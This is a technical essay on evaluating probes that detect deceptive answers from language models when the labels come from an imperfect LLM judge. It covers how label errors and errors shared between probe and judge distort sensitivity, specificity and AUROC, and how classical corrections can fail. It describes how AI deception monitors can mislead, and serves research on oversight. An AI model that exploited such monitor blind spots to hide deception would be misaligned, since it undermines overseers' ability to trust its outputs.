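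*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows that sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J are independent of prevalence only when the reference standard is perfect. This is easy to overlook because textbooks often recommend these metrics for not depending on prevalence. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 is scored against a reference that is right on 90% of each class. At a prevalence of 10%, the classifier detects 90 of the 180 cases that the reference labels positive, so its apparent sensitivity is 0.50. Errors in the reference can also inflate the apparent prevalence. A reference with an error rate of 18% makes a condition that affects 1% of cases look more than 18 times as common.

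When a behaviour is rare, the judge's false alarms matter much more than the cases it misses. At 10% prevalence, a judge that caught every deceptive answer but had the same false-alarm rate would raise the probe's apparent sensitivity only from 0.617 to 0.636. Halving the judge's false-alarm rate instead would raise it to 0.73.

When the target condition is very common, the distortion moves to specificity, because the judge's few negative labels then include many missed positives. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, met this problem with recordings of brain activity from emergency patients, many of which were abnormal. Specialists read the recordings with the patients' medical information, which served as the reference standard, and then without it. If the informed readings were perfect, the estimated specificity of the blind readings was 0.64. If the informed readings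 had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the estimate rose to 0.81. (Both estimates also allow for disagreement among the specialists.)

### A ceiling on the AUROC

The AUROC, the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, does not depend on a threshold, but it does depend on the labels. When the labels come from a judge, each pair consists of one transcript that the judge labelled deceptive and one that it labelled honest. In the example, there are three possibilities, where A is the probe's true AUROC:

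| The pair | Share of pairs | Chance that the transcript labelled deceptive scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels are right | 65.9% | A |
| Both labels are wrong | 0.4% | 1 − A |
| Only one label is right | 33.7% | ½ |

If only one label is right, the two transcripts have the same true status. The probe's scores are unrelated to the judge's errors, so either transcript is equally likely to score higher. Both labels are right with probability PPV × NPV and both are wrong with probability (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV). Adding up the three rows and simplifying gives

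apparent AUROC = ½ + (PPV + NPV − 1) × (true AUROC − ½)

The factor PPV + NPV − 1 is 0.655 for this judge, so the probe's measured advantage over random guessing is about two thirds of its true advantage. A true AUROC of 0.95 is measured as 0.795. A perfect probe would have a measured AUROC of 0.828, the average of the judge's PPV and NPV. This maximum is 0.926 when half of the transcripts are deceptive and 0.576 when 1% are.

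Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove this relation in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) derive it from a more general theorem about training loss functions in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*. Menon and colleagues also prove a version for balanced error, the average of the two error rates, which implies that Youden's J shrinks by the same factor. The probe's true J of 0.85 is therefore measured as 0.557.

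The factor depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every probe tested on them. A probe with a higher true AUROC than another will therefore also have a higher apparent AUROC, apart from sampling error. The same holds for J, which correctly ranks the probe with more false alarms last even though its apparent sensitivity is higher. Menon and colleagues present evidence that balanced error and AUROC are essentially the only measures with this immunity to label errors. As long as the errors are unrelated, a judge's labels can show which of two probes is better even when both scores are far too low. Close competitors become harder to tell apart, however, because a true difference of 0.03 in AUROC shrinks to 0.02. Scores from different datasets or judges are not comparable in this way.

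If we know the PPV and NPV, we can also run the formula backwards:

true AUROC = ½ + (apparent AUROC − ½) / (PPV + NPV − 1)

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) gives a version for data in which every positive label is right but the "negatives" are just unlabelled cases. A company would be in this position if it had some confirmed examples of deception and treated all its other transcripts as honest. The PPV is then 1, and the only unknown is how many deceptive answers the other transcripts contain.

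Such corrections can be large. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) corrected the ROC curve of a classifier for nuclear particles and found that the classifier was much more accurate than it had looked on test data with label errors, because many of the particles it seemed to get wrong had the wrong label.

### Undoing the distortion

Gart and Buck published a correction for sensitivity and specificity in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues published another in 1981. The two look different but are algebraically the same, as Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, point out. Call the four cells of the table a (both positive), b (only the probe positive), c (only the judge positive) and d (both negative), and let N be their total. If Se and Sp are the *judge's* sensitivity and specificity,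 the probe's true values are

sensitivity = [(a + b) × Sp − b] / [(a + c) − N × (1 − Sp)]

specificity = [(c + d) × Se − c] / [N × Se − (a + c)]

The reasoning behind the first formula is easiest to follow with the numbers from the example. If all 10,000 transcripts were honest, the judge would still label 5% of them, or 500, deceptive. It labels 1,350, which is 850 more. Each truly deceptive transcript has a 90% chance of this label instead of a 5% chance, so it adds 0.85 to the expected count, and 850 / 0.85 gives 1,000 deceptive transcripts. (This step alone corrects an estimate of prevalence, a use that dates back to *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).)

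The same argument works for the 1,350 transcripts that the probe flags. If all of them were honest, the judge would label 95% of them honest, or 1,282.5. It labels only 517.5 honest, a shortfall of 765, and 765 / 0.85 gives 900 flagged transcripts that are truly deceptive. The probe's sensitivity is 900 / 1,000, or 0.90. The two divisions by 0.85 cancel, so the formula reduces to 765 / 850 and does not include the judge's sensitivity. The formula for specificity gives (8,650 × 0.90 − 517.5) / (9,000 − 1,350), or 7,267.5 / 7,650, which is 0.95.

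The correction can work even when the judge is less accurate than the probe. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 and a reference with only 0.80 and 0.70. At the prevalence they used, 30%, the test's apparent sensitivity would be about 0.53. The correction recovered the true value, although they recommend more than 200 cases in this situation.

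In a study of 261 HIV patients, doctors compared a cell test for precancerous changes with a biopsy. Earlier research had put the biopsy's sensitivity at 0.74 and its specificity at 0.91. Applying the same correction raised the cell test's sensitivity from an apparent 0.65 to 0.89, and its specificity from 0.89 to 0.96.

A third method in their comparison, attributed to a 1996 paper by Brenner, changed the same sensitivity from 0.65 to 0.50. Its estimates were often worse than the uncorrected ones. Sherwin thinks that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues misread Brenner, whose equations predict the *apparent* values from the true ones. The algebra supports him, because the formula they tested has exactly the form of the equation for apparent sensitivity. Applying it to an already distorted value therefore distorts that value a second time.

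### How well the judge's error rates are known

The correction assumes that we know the judge's error rates, that these rates are the same for all cases with the same true status, and that the judge's errors are unrelated to the probe's. Knowing the rates is realistic in some fields. In *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), data owners flip some labels at random to protect privacy. They choose the flip probability, so the correction can use the exact value. In medicine, the rates usually come from an earlier validation study. Sherwin began his work because of a brain scan for a form of dementia. Doctors had evaluated the scan against diagnostic criteria with a known sensitivity of 0.83 and specificity of 0.95.

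Small mistakes in these rates can have large effects. Suppose the researchers in the transcript example believe the judge's specificity is 0.96, when it is really 0.95. Their corrected sensitivity for the probe is then 0.82 instead of 0.90. If they believe it is 0.94, they get a sensitivity of 1.002, which is impossible. Errors of this size would be common, because an estimate based on 200 human-checked honest transcripts would have a standard error of about 0.015.

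At low prevalence, the correction can produce impossible values. With 1% of the transcripts deceptive, the judge labels 585 of them deceptive. A researcher who assumed a specificity of 0.94 would expect 600 such labels even if every transcript were honest, and so would estimate a negative number of deceptive answers. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues warn of impossible results when the prevalence is below 10% or above 90%. In a study of tooth decay with an estimated prevalence of 6%, the corrected sensitivity of a fluorescence camera was 1.09. In simulations with a prevalence of 1%, the average estimate was in the trillions because the denominator was sometimes almost zero. Impossible values alert researchers to a problem that they could miss with a plausible value like 0.82.

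For a language-model judge, researchers have to estimate the rates from human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this for seven judges that chose the better of two chatbot answers, treating people's preferences as the truth. But in one analysis of language-processing papers, fewer than 8% of the studies with a model as judge explicitly validated it against human judgment (cited in Vaugrante and Hagendorff, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, 2026).

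Using the rates from somebody else's validation is risky, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment shows. They had ten models judge whether answers to 600 very hard questions were correct, with the verified answer in front of them. Varying the prompt and the amount of reasoning gave 60 versions of the judge, with accuracies from 92.7% to 98.3% and an average of 96.5%. But the versions made different kinds of mistakes. Wrong answers that were accepted made up 81.3% of the errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. The model mattered even more. On questions where nearly all versions agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, and GPT-5.5 only by rejecting right ones.

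The judge's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to make the correction. Two judges could each mislabel 350 of the 10,000 transcripts and distort the probe's results differently. If one judge's errors are all honest answers labelled deceptive, the probe's apparent sensitivity is 0.68. If the other's are all deceptive answers labelled honest, the apparent sensitivity is 0.90, its true value, but the apparent specificity falls to 0.92.

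The 96.5% probably overstates the judges' accuracy somewhat. When at least 90% of the versions agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth, so a mistake that nearly all the versions made would have counted as correct. Deciding whether an answer is deceptive is also harder than comparing it with a verified solution.

### Easy and hard cases

A judge's error rates also vary from case to case. In the same experiment, two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed on 4.1% of all answers, but on 36.5% of the 47 that Vaugrante and Hagendorff classed as ambiguous. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge often accepted generic answers that lacked a necessary detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry. Most of the good answers it rejected were more specific than the short official answer it compared them with. Its error rates on another set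 of legal questions would depend on how many official answers were short.

This matters when researchers measure a judge's accuracy on one set of cases and use the judge on another. Suppose its specificity is 0.99 on easy honest transcripts and 0.79 on hard ones. If a fifth of the honest transcripts are hard, the average is 0.95, as in the example. In a new set where half are hard, the average is 0.89. Even if the probe does equally well on both kinds and its true sensitivity is still 0.90, its apparent sensitivity falls to 0.45, and a correction that still uses 0.95 raises it only to 0.57.

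*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a partial remedy. The stratified version of its method allows the judge's error rates to differ between groups of outputs. Researchers can also stratify the classical correction if they can tell easy transcripts from hard ones and have enough human labels for each group. Often they can't divide the transcripts that cleanly. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) considers errors that become gradually more likely as a case gets closer to the boundary between the two classes, and calls this a reasonable model of human labelling. If a judge and a probe both make more errors near the boundary, their errors will tend to fall on the same transcripts and will no longer be unrelated.

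The AUROC ceiling can show that at least one of the assumptions has failed. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find made-up names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled each item after looking it up on the web. To check the labels, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. The researchers acknowledge that such labelling errors create a "performance ceiling".

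By the formula, these error rates would limit even a perfect probe to an apparent AUROC of about 0.82, which it could reach only if roughly half of the items were made up. Yet on the two sets of long answers, the probes for the two main models scored between 0.85 and 0.91 against Claude's labels.

One possible explanation is that Claude labels ordinary answers more accurately than it finds planted errors, so the measured rates are wrong for the answers used to test the probes. There is little support for this, since a human annotator who checked 50 ordinary labels agreed with only 84% of them, though with so few labels the true figure could be 90%. The other possibility is that the probes, which Obeso and colleagues also trained on Claude's labels, make some of the same mistakes as Claude.

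## When the method and the judge make the same mistakes

The hallucination probes of Obeso and colleagues scored higher against Claude's labels than any probe could if its errors were unrelated to Claude's, given Claude's measured error rates. Shared errors would explain this. When a judge mislabels an honest answer as deceptive and the probe flags the same answer, the evaluation counts the probe's false alarm as a success. A single evaluation can contain both shared errors, which make a probe look better than it is, and unrelated label errors, which make it look worse.

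### Adding shared errors to the formulas

Statisticians measure shared errors by a *covariance*. Among the deceptive transcripts, this is the share that the probe and the judge both catch, minus the share they would both catch if their errors were unrelated. The honest transcripts have a covariance of their own. With c₁ for the deceptive transcripts and c₀ for the honest ones,

P(probe + and judge + | deceptive) = probe's sensitivity × judge's sensitivity + c₁

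P(probe − and judge − | honest) = probe's specificity × judge's specificity + c₀

In *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, Dendukuri and Joseph (2001) attribute equations of this kind to a 1985 paper by P. M. Vacek. The covariance doesn't change the individual error rates of the probe and the judge. A covariance of 0.01 therefore adds 1% of the transcripts to those that both get right and 1% to those that both get wrong, and it takes 1% from those that only the probe gets right and 1% from those that only the judge gets right.

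The error rates also limit how large a covariance can be. The probe and the judge can't both catch more deceptive answers than the less sensitive of them catches alone, and their misses can't overlap less than arithmetic allows. If Se_p and Se_j are their sensitivities,

max(0, Se_p + Se_j − 1) − Se_p × Se_j ≤ c₁ ≤ min(Se_p, Se_j) − Se_p × Se_j

and the limits for c₀ are the same with specificities in place of sensitivities. In the transcript example, where the probe and the judge both have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, c₁ lies between −0.01 and 0.09 and c₀ between −0.0025 and 0.0475. The lower limits are close to zero because two accurate tests rarely err on the same case even by chance, so there is little overlap to remove.

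Suppose both covariances are at half their maximum, 0.045 and 0.02375. The 1,000 deceptive and 9,000 honest transcripts then divide as follows:

| | Deceptive, unrelated errors | Deceptive, half the maximum | Honest, unrelated errors | Honest, half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 810 | 855 | 22.5 | 236.25 |
| Only the probe positive | 90 | 45 | 427.5 | 213.75 |
| Only the judge positive | 90 | 45 | 427.5 | 213.75 |
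| Both negative | 10 | 55 | 8,122.5 | 8,336.25 |

The probe now flags 1,091.25 of the 1,350 transcripts that the judge labels deceptive, so its apparent sensitivity is 0.808 instead of 0.617. Its apparent specificity is 0.970 instead of 0.940. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive the general formulas:

apparent sensitivity = value with unrelated errors + s / P(judge +)

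apparent specificity = value with unrelated errors + s / P(judge −)

s = prevalence × c₁ + (1 − prevalence) × c₀

Here s is 0.1 × 0.045 + 0.9 × 0.02375, or about 0.026, so shared errors move about 259 of the 10,000 transcripts into the "both positive" group. Of these, 214 are honest, so most of the gain in apparent sensitivity comes from false alarms that the probe shares with the judge.

As the covariances grow, the apparent sensitivity reaches the true value of 0.90 at about 74% of their maximum, then exceeds it. The match at 74% is a coincidence, and the apparent specificity at that point is 0.984 instead of 0.95. At the maximum, the probe and the judge make exactly the same mistakes, so both measures are 1. No covariances in this example make both measures correct at once, because the apparent sensitivity is correct only when s is 0.038 and the apparent specificity only when s is 0.0085.

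Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. When two probes' errors are unrelated to the judge's, the probe with the higher true Youden's J also has the higher J when scored against the judge's labels. Suppose the original probe's errors are unrelated to the judge's, but a second, worse probe shares errors with the judge at half the maximum covariance. The second probe has a true sensitivity of 0.80 and a true specificity of 0.92. Its apparent sensitivity is 0.743, against 0.617 for the original, and both have an apparent specificity of 0.940, so the worse probe looks better. About a fifth of the maximum covariance is enough to give it the higher apparent J.

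### Typhoid and other medical examples

Blood culture for typhoid finds only about half of all infections but hardly ever gives a false positive. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) uses a constructed example to show what happens when researchers judge a new test against blood culture. The example assumes that 20% of patients have typhoid, that culture has 50% sensitivity and 100% specificity, and that the new test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

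Out of 1,000 patients, 200 have typhoid. Culture finds 100 of them, and a new test finds 160, so its true sensitivity is 80%. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, the new test finds 80 of the 100 infections that culture found, and its apparent sensitivity is correct. But if the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the new test finds 96 of those 100 and 64 of the 100 that culture missed, so its apparent sensitivity is 96%.

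A correlation of 0.4 is stronger than it sounds here, because the two sensitivities differ so much that the correlation can't exceed 0.5. Since the correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two tests' standard deviations, 0.4 corresponds to 80% of the maximum covariance. Storey and colleagues think a new test is unlikely to be unrelated to the older ones, since the tests often detect related biological markers, but they also say that the size of the correlation is largely unknown. In their meta-analysis, 16 comparisons of PCR with blood culture gave PCR an average sensitivity of 96%. This matches the invented example only by coincidence, but the example shows that such a result is compatible with a true sensitivity of 80%.

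They also tried a less specific reference, with a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. The new test's apparent sensitivity against this reference was 51.0% with unrelated errors, 66.8% at a correlation of 0.4 and 78.6% at a correlation of 0.7. The last figure is close to the true sensitivity, but the apparent specificity rose over the same range from 87.0% to 98.3%, well above the true 90%.

Shared errors can make a test look either better or worse than it is. In *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) checked the opinion that they always make it look better. For a test and a reference that both have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, they found that a moderate positive dependence makes sensitivity look too low at low prevalence and too high at high prevalence, and does the opposite to specificity. At half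 the maximum covariance, for example, the formulas give an apparent sensitivity of 0.69 and an apparent specificity of 0.89 when 10% of cases are positive. When 90% are positive, the apparent sensitivity is 0.89 and the apparent specificity is 0.69.

Foody shows how large the inflation can be, using a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, no better than a coin toss. The reference mislabels 30% of each class, always on cases that the classifier also gets wrong. If half of the cases are positive, the classifier's apparent sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80. A real coin could not achieve this, because its errors would be unrelated to the reference's. But a probe could come close if it detected a property that has nothing to do with deception and often misleads the judge.

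### Why the classical correction fails

The correction of Gart and Buck, and of Staquet and colleagues, assumes unrelated errors. Applied to the table with half the maximum covariance, it gives

sensitivity = (1,350 × 0.95 − 258.75) / (1,350 − 500) = 1,023.75 / 850 = 1.20

which is impossible. The correction attributes all of the probe's lost sensitivity to unrelated errors in the labels and adds it back, although shared errors have already hidden much of that loss. A little algebra gives the size of the mistake:

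corrected sensitivity = true sensitivity + s / (prevalence × judge's J)

corrected specificity = true specificity + s / ((1 − prevalence) × judge's J)

In the uncorrected sensitivity, shared errors add s divided by 0.135, the share of transcripts that the judge labels deceptive. In the corrected one they add s divided by 0.085. The correction removes the effect of unrelated errors but makes the effect of shared ones about 1.6 times as large:

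| Share of the maximum covariance | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Corrected sensitivity | Corrected specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.617 | 0.940 | 0.90 | 0.950 |
| 10% | 0.655 | 0.946 | 0.96 | 0.957 |
| 50% | 0.808 | 0.970 | 1.20 | 0.984 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1.51 | 1.018 |

The corrected sensitivity exceeds 1 only when the covariances are above about 16% of their maximum. Below that, the result is wrong but looks plausible. At 10%, the corrected sensitivity is 0.96, so researchers would conclude that the probe misses 4% of deceptive answers, when it misses 10%. The uncorrected sensitivity of 0.655 is much further from the truth, so mild dependence is no reason to avoid the correction.

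A less sensitive probe is more worrying, because its corrected sensitivity can rise a long way before it becomes impossible. If a probe catches only 60% of deceptive answers, with a specificity of 0.95 and half the maximum covariance, its apparent sensitivity is 0.597, which is almost exactly right. The correction raises this to 0.89, which wouldn't make researchers suspicious.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues tested the correction with dependent errors in their comparison of methods. They simulated an index test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 and a reference with 0.90 for both. Their supplement reports eight combinations of covariances, some negative, each with 200 samples of 1,000 patients at 100 prevalences. Every method did poorly, including a version by Brenner designed for tests whose errors are positively correlated. The classical correction's estimates also varied with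 prevalence, which doesn't happen when errors are unrelated. They varied because s is divided by the prevalence in the algebra above. With a covariance of 0.05 in both groups, one of their scenarios, the corrected sensitivity should be about 1.01 at 30% prevalence, 0.93 at 50% and 0.87 at 90%, compared with a true value of 0.80.

Very high or low prevalence can also produce an impossible result, so such a result doesn't prove that the errors are shared. For dependent tests, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues recommend latent class models, some of which include terms for the dependence.

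Even without any assumption about shared errors, the judge's error rates limit what the probe's sensitivity and specificity could be. In the table with half the maximum covariance, researchers can use those rates to work out that the judge's 1,350 positive labels cover 900 deceptive answers and 450 honest ones. The probe flags about 1,091 of these transcripts. At most 450 of them are honest, so at least 641 are deceptive, and the probe's sensitivity is at least 0.64. At the other extreme, the probe could have flagged all 900, as well as the 100 deceptive answers that the judge missed. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 0.64 to 1. The range for specificity is much narrower, from 0.92 to 0.96. To estimate sensitivity more precisely, researchers need to know something about how the errors overlap.

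### How a probe and a judge come to share errors

The most direct way for a probe to pick up a judge's mistakes is to be trained on the judge's labels. Random mistakes give the probe no pattern to learn, and with enough training data they largely average out. But if the judge regularly labels sarcastic answers as deceptive, and the model's activations indicate sarcasm, a probe that flags sarcasm will fit the training labels better than one that detects only deception. Testing the probe on new transcripts doesn't reveal the problem if the same judge labelled them, because those labels contain the same pattern.

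Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their deception probes in this way. The probes read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while it processed recorded transcripts. For outright false claims, the AUROC was 0.979. If the probe's errors were unrelated to the judge's, the average of the judge's PPV and NPV would have to be at least 0.979. Even if all 295 negative labels were right, only one or two of the 37 positive labels could be wrong. The judge may well have been that accurate, since it could compare each claim with a log of what the agent had done. But shared mistakes would also produce a high score, so we can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right. A second probe trained on human labels would help to separate them. If both probes did equally well against human labels, but the one trained on the judge's labels did better against the judge's, then that probe had learned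 some of the judge's mistakes.

A probe can also share errors with a judge that wasn't involved in its training, if both rely on the same surface cue. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight linear probes for truth, lying or deception on a dataset of personas that contradict the facts, and reports failures on role-play. The probes had very different training data. One learned from true and false statements about cities and from Spanish-to-English translations, another from 129,776 chat responses, and a third from a single pair of answers, "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" Anyone can check the labels on statements about cities, so a probe trained on them can't have learned a judge's mistakes from those labels. It might still respond to falsehood in general, and flag a model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request. A judge told to look for false claims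 might well make the same mistake.

A narrow pattern like this can have a large effect. Suppose that 270 of the 9,000 honest transcripts are role-play, that the probe and the judge flag all of them, and that their other errors are unrelated. Each still has a specificity of 0.95. The covariance among honest transcripts is then 0.028, or 59% of its maximum, and the probe's apparent sensitivity rises from 0.617 to 0.80.

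Some cases are also hard for any method. Dendukuri and Joseph give the example of a stool examination for parasites, which is more sensitive in severely ill patients because they carry more parasites. If severity also affects a second test, both tests will tend to miss the same mild cases. Similarly, a probe and a judge might both miss a subtly misleading answer.

General difficulty usually has a smaller effect than a shared blind spot. In the earlier example of easy and hard transcripts, the judge's specificity is 0.99 on the easy honest ones and 0.79 on the hard fifth. Suppose the same is true of the probe. Both then raise false alarms at 21 times the rate on the hard cases, yet the covariance is only 0.0064, or 13% of the maximum, and the apparent sensitivity rises only to 0.66. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) supports this, finding that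 the covariance is largest when a yes-or-no factor has a very strong effect on both tests, and that ignoring dependence in a latent class model generally causes little bias when the effects are moderate. Dependence biases the classical correction more. In the example with hard transcripts, the correction would give a sensitivity of 0.97 instead of 0.90.

Errors can also be negatively related. Subtil and colleagues mention tests that detect different subgroups of patients, so each tends to catch what the other misses. A probe that detects lies about the model's own actions and a judge that is better at spotting false facts about the world might behave like this. In the transcript example, the covariances have lower limits, so a negative relation could reduce the apparent sensitivity only from 0.617 to 0.593.

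Finally, the judge may be closely related to the model under study. Suppose a model mistakes an invented citation for a real one. A probe that looks for signs of uncertainty in the model's activations may find none, and a judge with similar training may accept the citation too. How common this is depends on how often different language models make the same mistakes.

### Language models that agree on wrong answers

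*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, Stanford's leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. On HELM, when both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

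Shared origins explain some of this agreement. When two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models.

On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing a base architecture with another 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more, even across developers. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore help less than hoped if both models are highly accurate. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Goel and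 colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its similarity measure adjusts for the models' accuracy and uses the probabilities they assign to each answer.

Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong and measure how often the wrong answers match. Their percentages, including the 60%, are therefore not covariances and don't show how often both models are wrong on the same question. That frequency matters for a probe and a judge that give yes-or-no labels, because two wrong yes-or-no answers always match.

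Their experiment with ratings comes a little closer. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings to get each model's errors. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings. If a person rates a résumé too low, every model that rates it correctly will appear to have rated it too high by the same amount.

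Kim and colleagues also used one model as the judge and scored the others against its answers, much as a probe is scored against a judge's labels. Models less accurate than the judge got scores that were too high, especially if they came from the same developer as the judge. More accurate models got scores that were too low, as an accurate explainer does when the gold description is wrong.

An invented example shows how a judge can overrate a weaker model and underrate a stronger one. Suppose the judge answers 80% of questions correctly and a weaker model 60%. Both are right on 55% of the questions, only the weaker model is right on 5%, and both are wrong on 15%. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the judge accepts 55% + 9% of the weaker model's answers, for a score of 64%. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, with three wrong options per question, the score would be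 55% + 5%, which equals the model's true accuracy. Suppose a stronger model is right on 90% of questions, including 14% that the judge gets wrong, and both are wrong on 6%. With the same 60% match rate, it scores 76% + 3.6%, or about 80%, which is below its true accuracy of 90%.

Researchers usually discuss this kind of favouritism as *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to give higher marks to its own output. A common precaution is to use a judge that did not write any of the answers. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the judge only supplied the answer key and never read the other models' answers. The inflation can't have come from the judge recognising a familiar style, because it arose when models gave the same wrong answers as the judge. Panels of judges also call for care, since their members may share wrong answers. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error separately for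 each combination of model and judge, using data with known answers.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether judges make more mistakes on questions that they can't answer themselves. Six models answered 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and three people with training in finance graded each of the 1,200 answers. After the researchers had removed the answers without a clear human verdict, 1,036 remained. Five of the models then graded these answers, either without a reference answer, with the judge's own answer as a reference, or with one written by a person. The table gives the agreement scores of four judges with the human graders:

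| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
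| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

(These can't be simple percentages of agreement. GPT-4o's overall score without a reference is 0.48, higher than both of its parts, so the scores probably allow for chance.)

Without a reference answer, three of the four judges agreed with people far less on questions they had answered wrongly themselves. The fourth, Yi, graded poorly whether or not it had answered correctly. Human references closed this gap, but references written by the judge did not, as expected when the judge had the answer wrong. Krumdick and colleagues report that human references also reduced self-preference. With human references, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more than GPT-4o did with references written by a model.

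Model-written references can be wrong even in established benchmarks. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of an arithmetic error. A judge that graded against this reference would reject every correct answer and accept the answer of any model that had made the same error.

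All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would fail fewer of the questions. But researchers also give current judges harder material, and a judge will still tend to make most of its mistakes on the cases that are hardest for it. If a probe has trouble with the same cases, its errors will overlap with the judge's. Outside information can reduce this overlap, as the human references did. The action logs that Zhang and colleagues gave their judge may have had a similar effect.

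### From judged answers to probes

Kim et al. and Krumdick et al. studied models that answer questions and models that grade the answers. A probe instead reads another model's activations, which may carry information that the model's answer does not reveal. A probe might therefore be right where the model and the judge are both wrong, and its errors might overlap with the judge's less than another model's errors would. But training the probe on the judge's labels tends to increase that overlap. We can't tell from correlations between language models which effect is larger, and 60% agreement on wrong answers is no basis for choosing a value of c₁ or c₀.

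Researchers can measure the overlap directly if people have labelled some of the transcripts, usually to check the judge. They can run the probe on those same transcripts, which takes almost no extra work, and count how often the probe and the judge are both wrong.

Shared mistakes are rare, which makes them hard to measure. In 200 honest transcripts from the example, we would expect 0.5 shared false alarms if the errors were unrelated, about 2 if a fifth of the transcripts were hard for both the method and the judge, and about 6 if both flagged all role-play. Six would be strong evidence that the errors are related, but two would not, because unrelated errors would produce two or more about 9% of the time. A sample of this size can therefore reveal strong dependence, but not the milder dependence that makes a corrected sensitivity wrong but still plausible. Shared mistakes on deceptive transcripts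 are even harder to measure, because at 10% prevalence people would have to read about 2,000 random transcripts to find 200 deceptive ones.

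## Correcting with a sample of human labels

Once people have labeled some of the transcripts, the researchers have a *calibration set*, a sample in which every transcript has both the judge's label and a human one. They can use it to estimate both how often the model deceives its users and how accurately the probe detects this. Most published corrections for language-model judges estimate only the first, because benchmarks usually report a single rate, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct or safe. But a company could know that exactly 10% of answers are deceptive without knowing whether its probe catches 90% of them or only 60%.

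### Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

In the transcript example, 10% of the answers are deceptive, but the judge labels 13.5% of them deceptive. Let θ be the true share, and let Se and Sp be the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge's positive labels are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms, so their share of all labels is

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

and solving for θ gives

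θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The denominator is the judge's Youden's J. The formula is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests, and it is the same calculation that recovered the count of 1,000 deceptive transcripts in the classical accuracy correction. Without the correction, this judge's estimate of the deception rate is too high when fewer than a third of the answers are deceptive and too low when more are. At exactly a third, its false alarms and misses cancel out.

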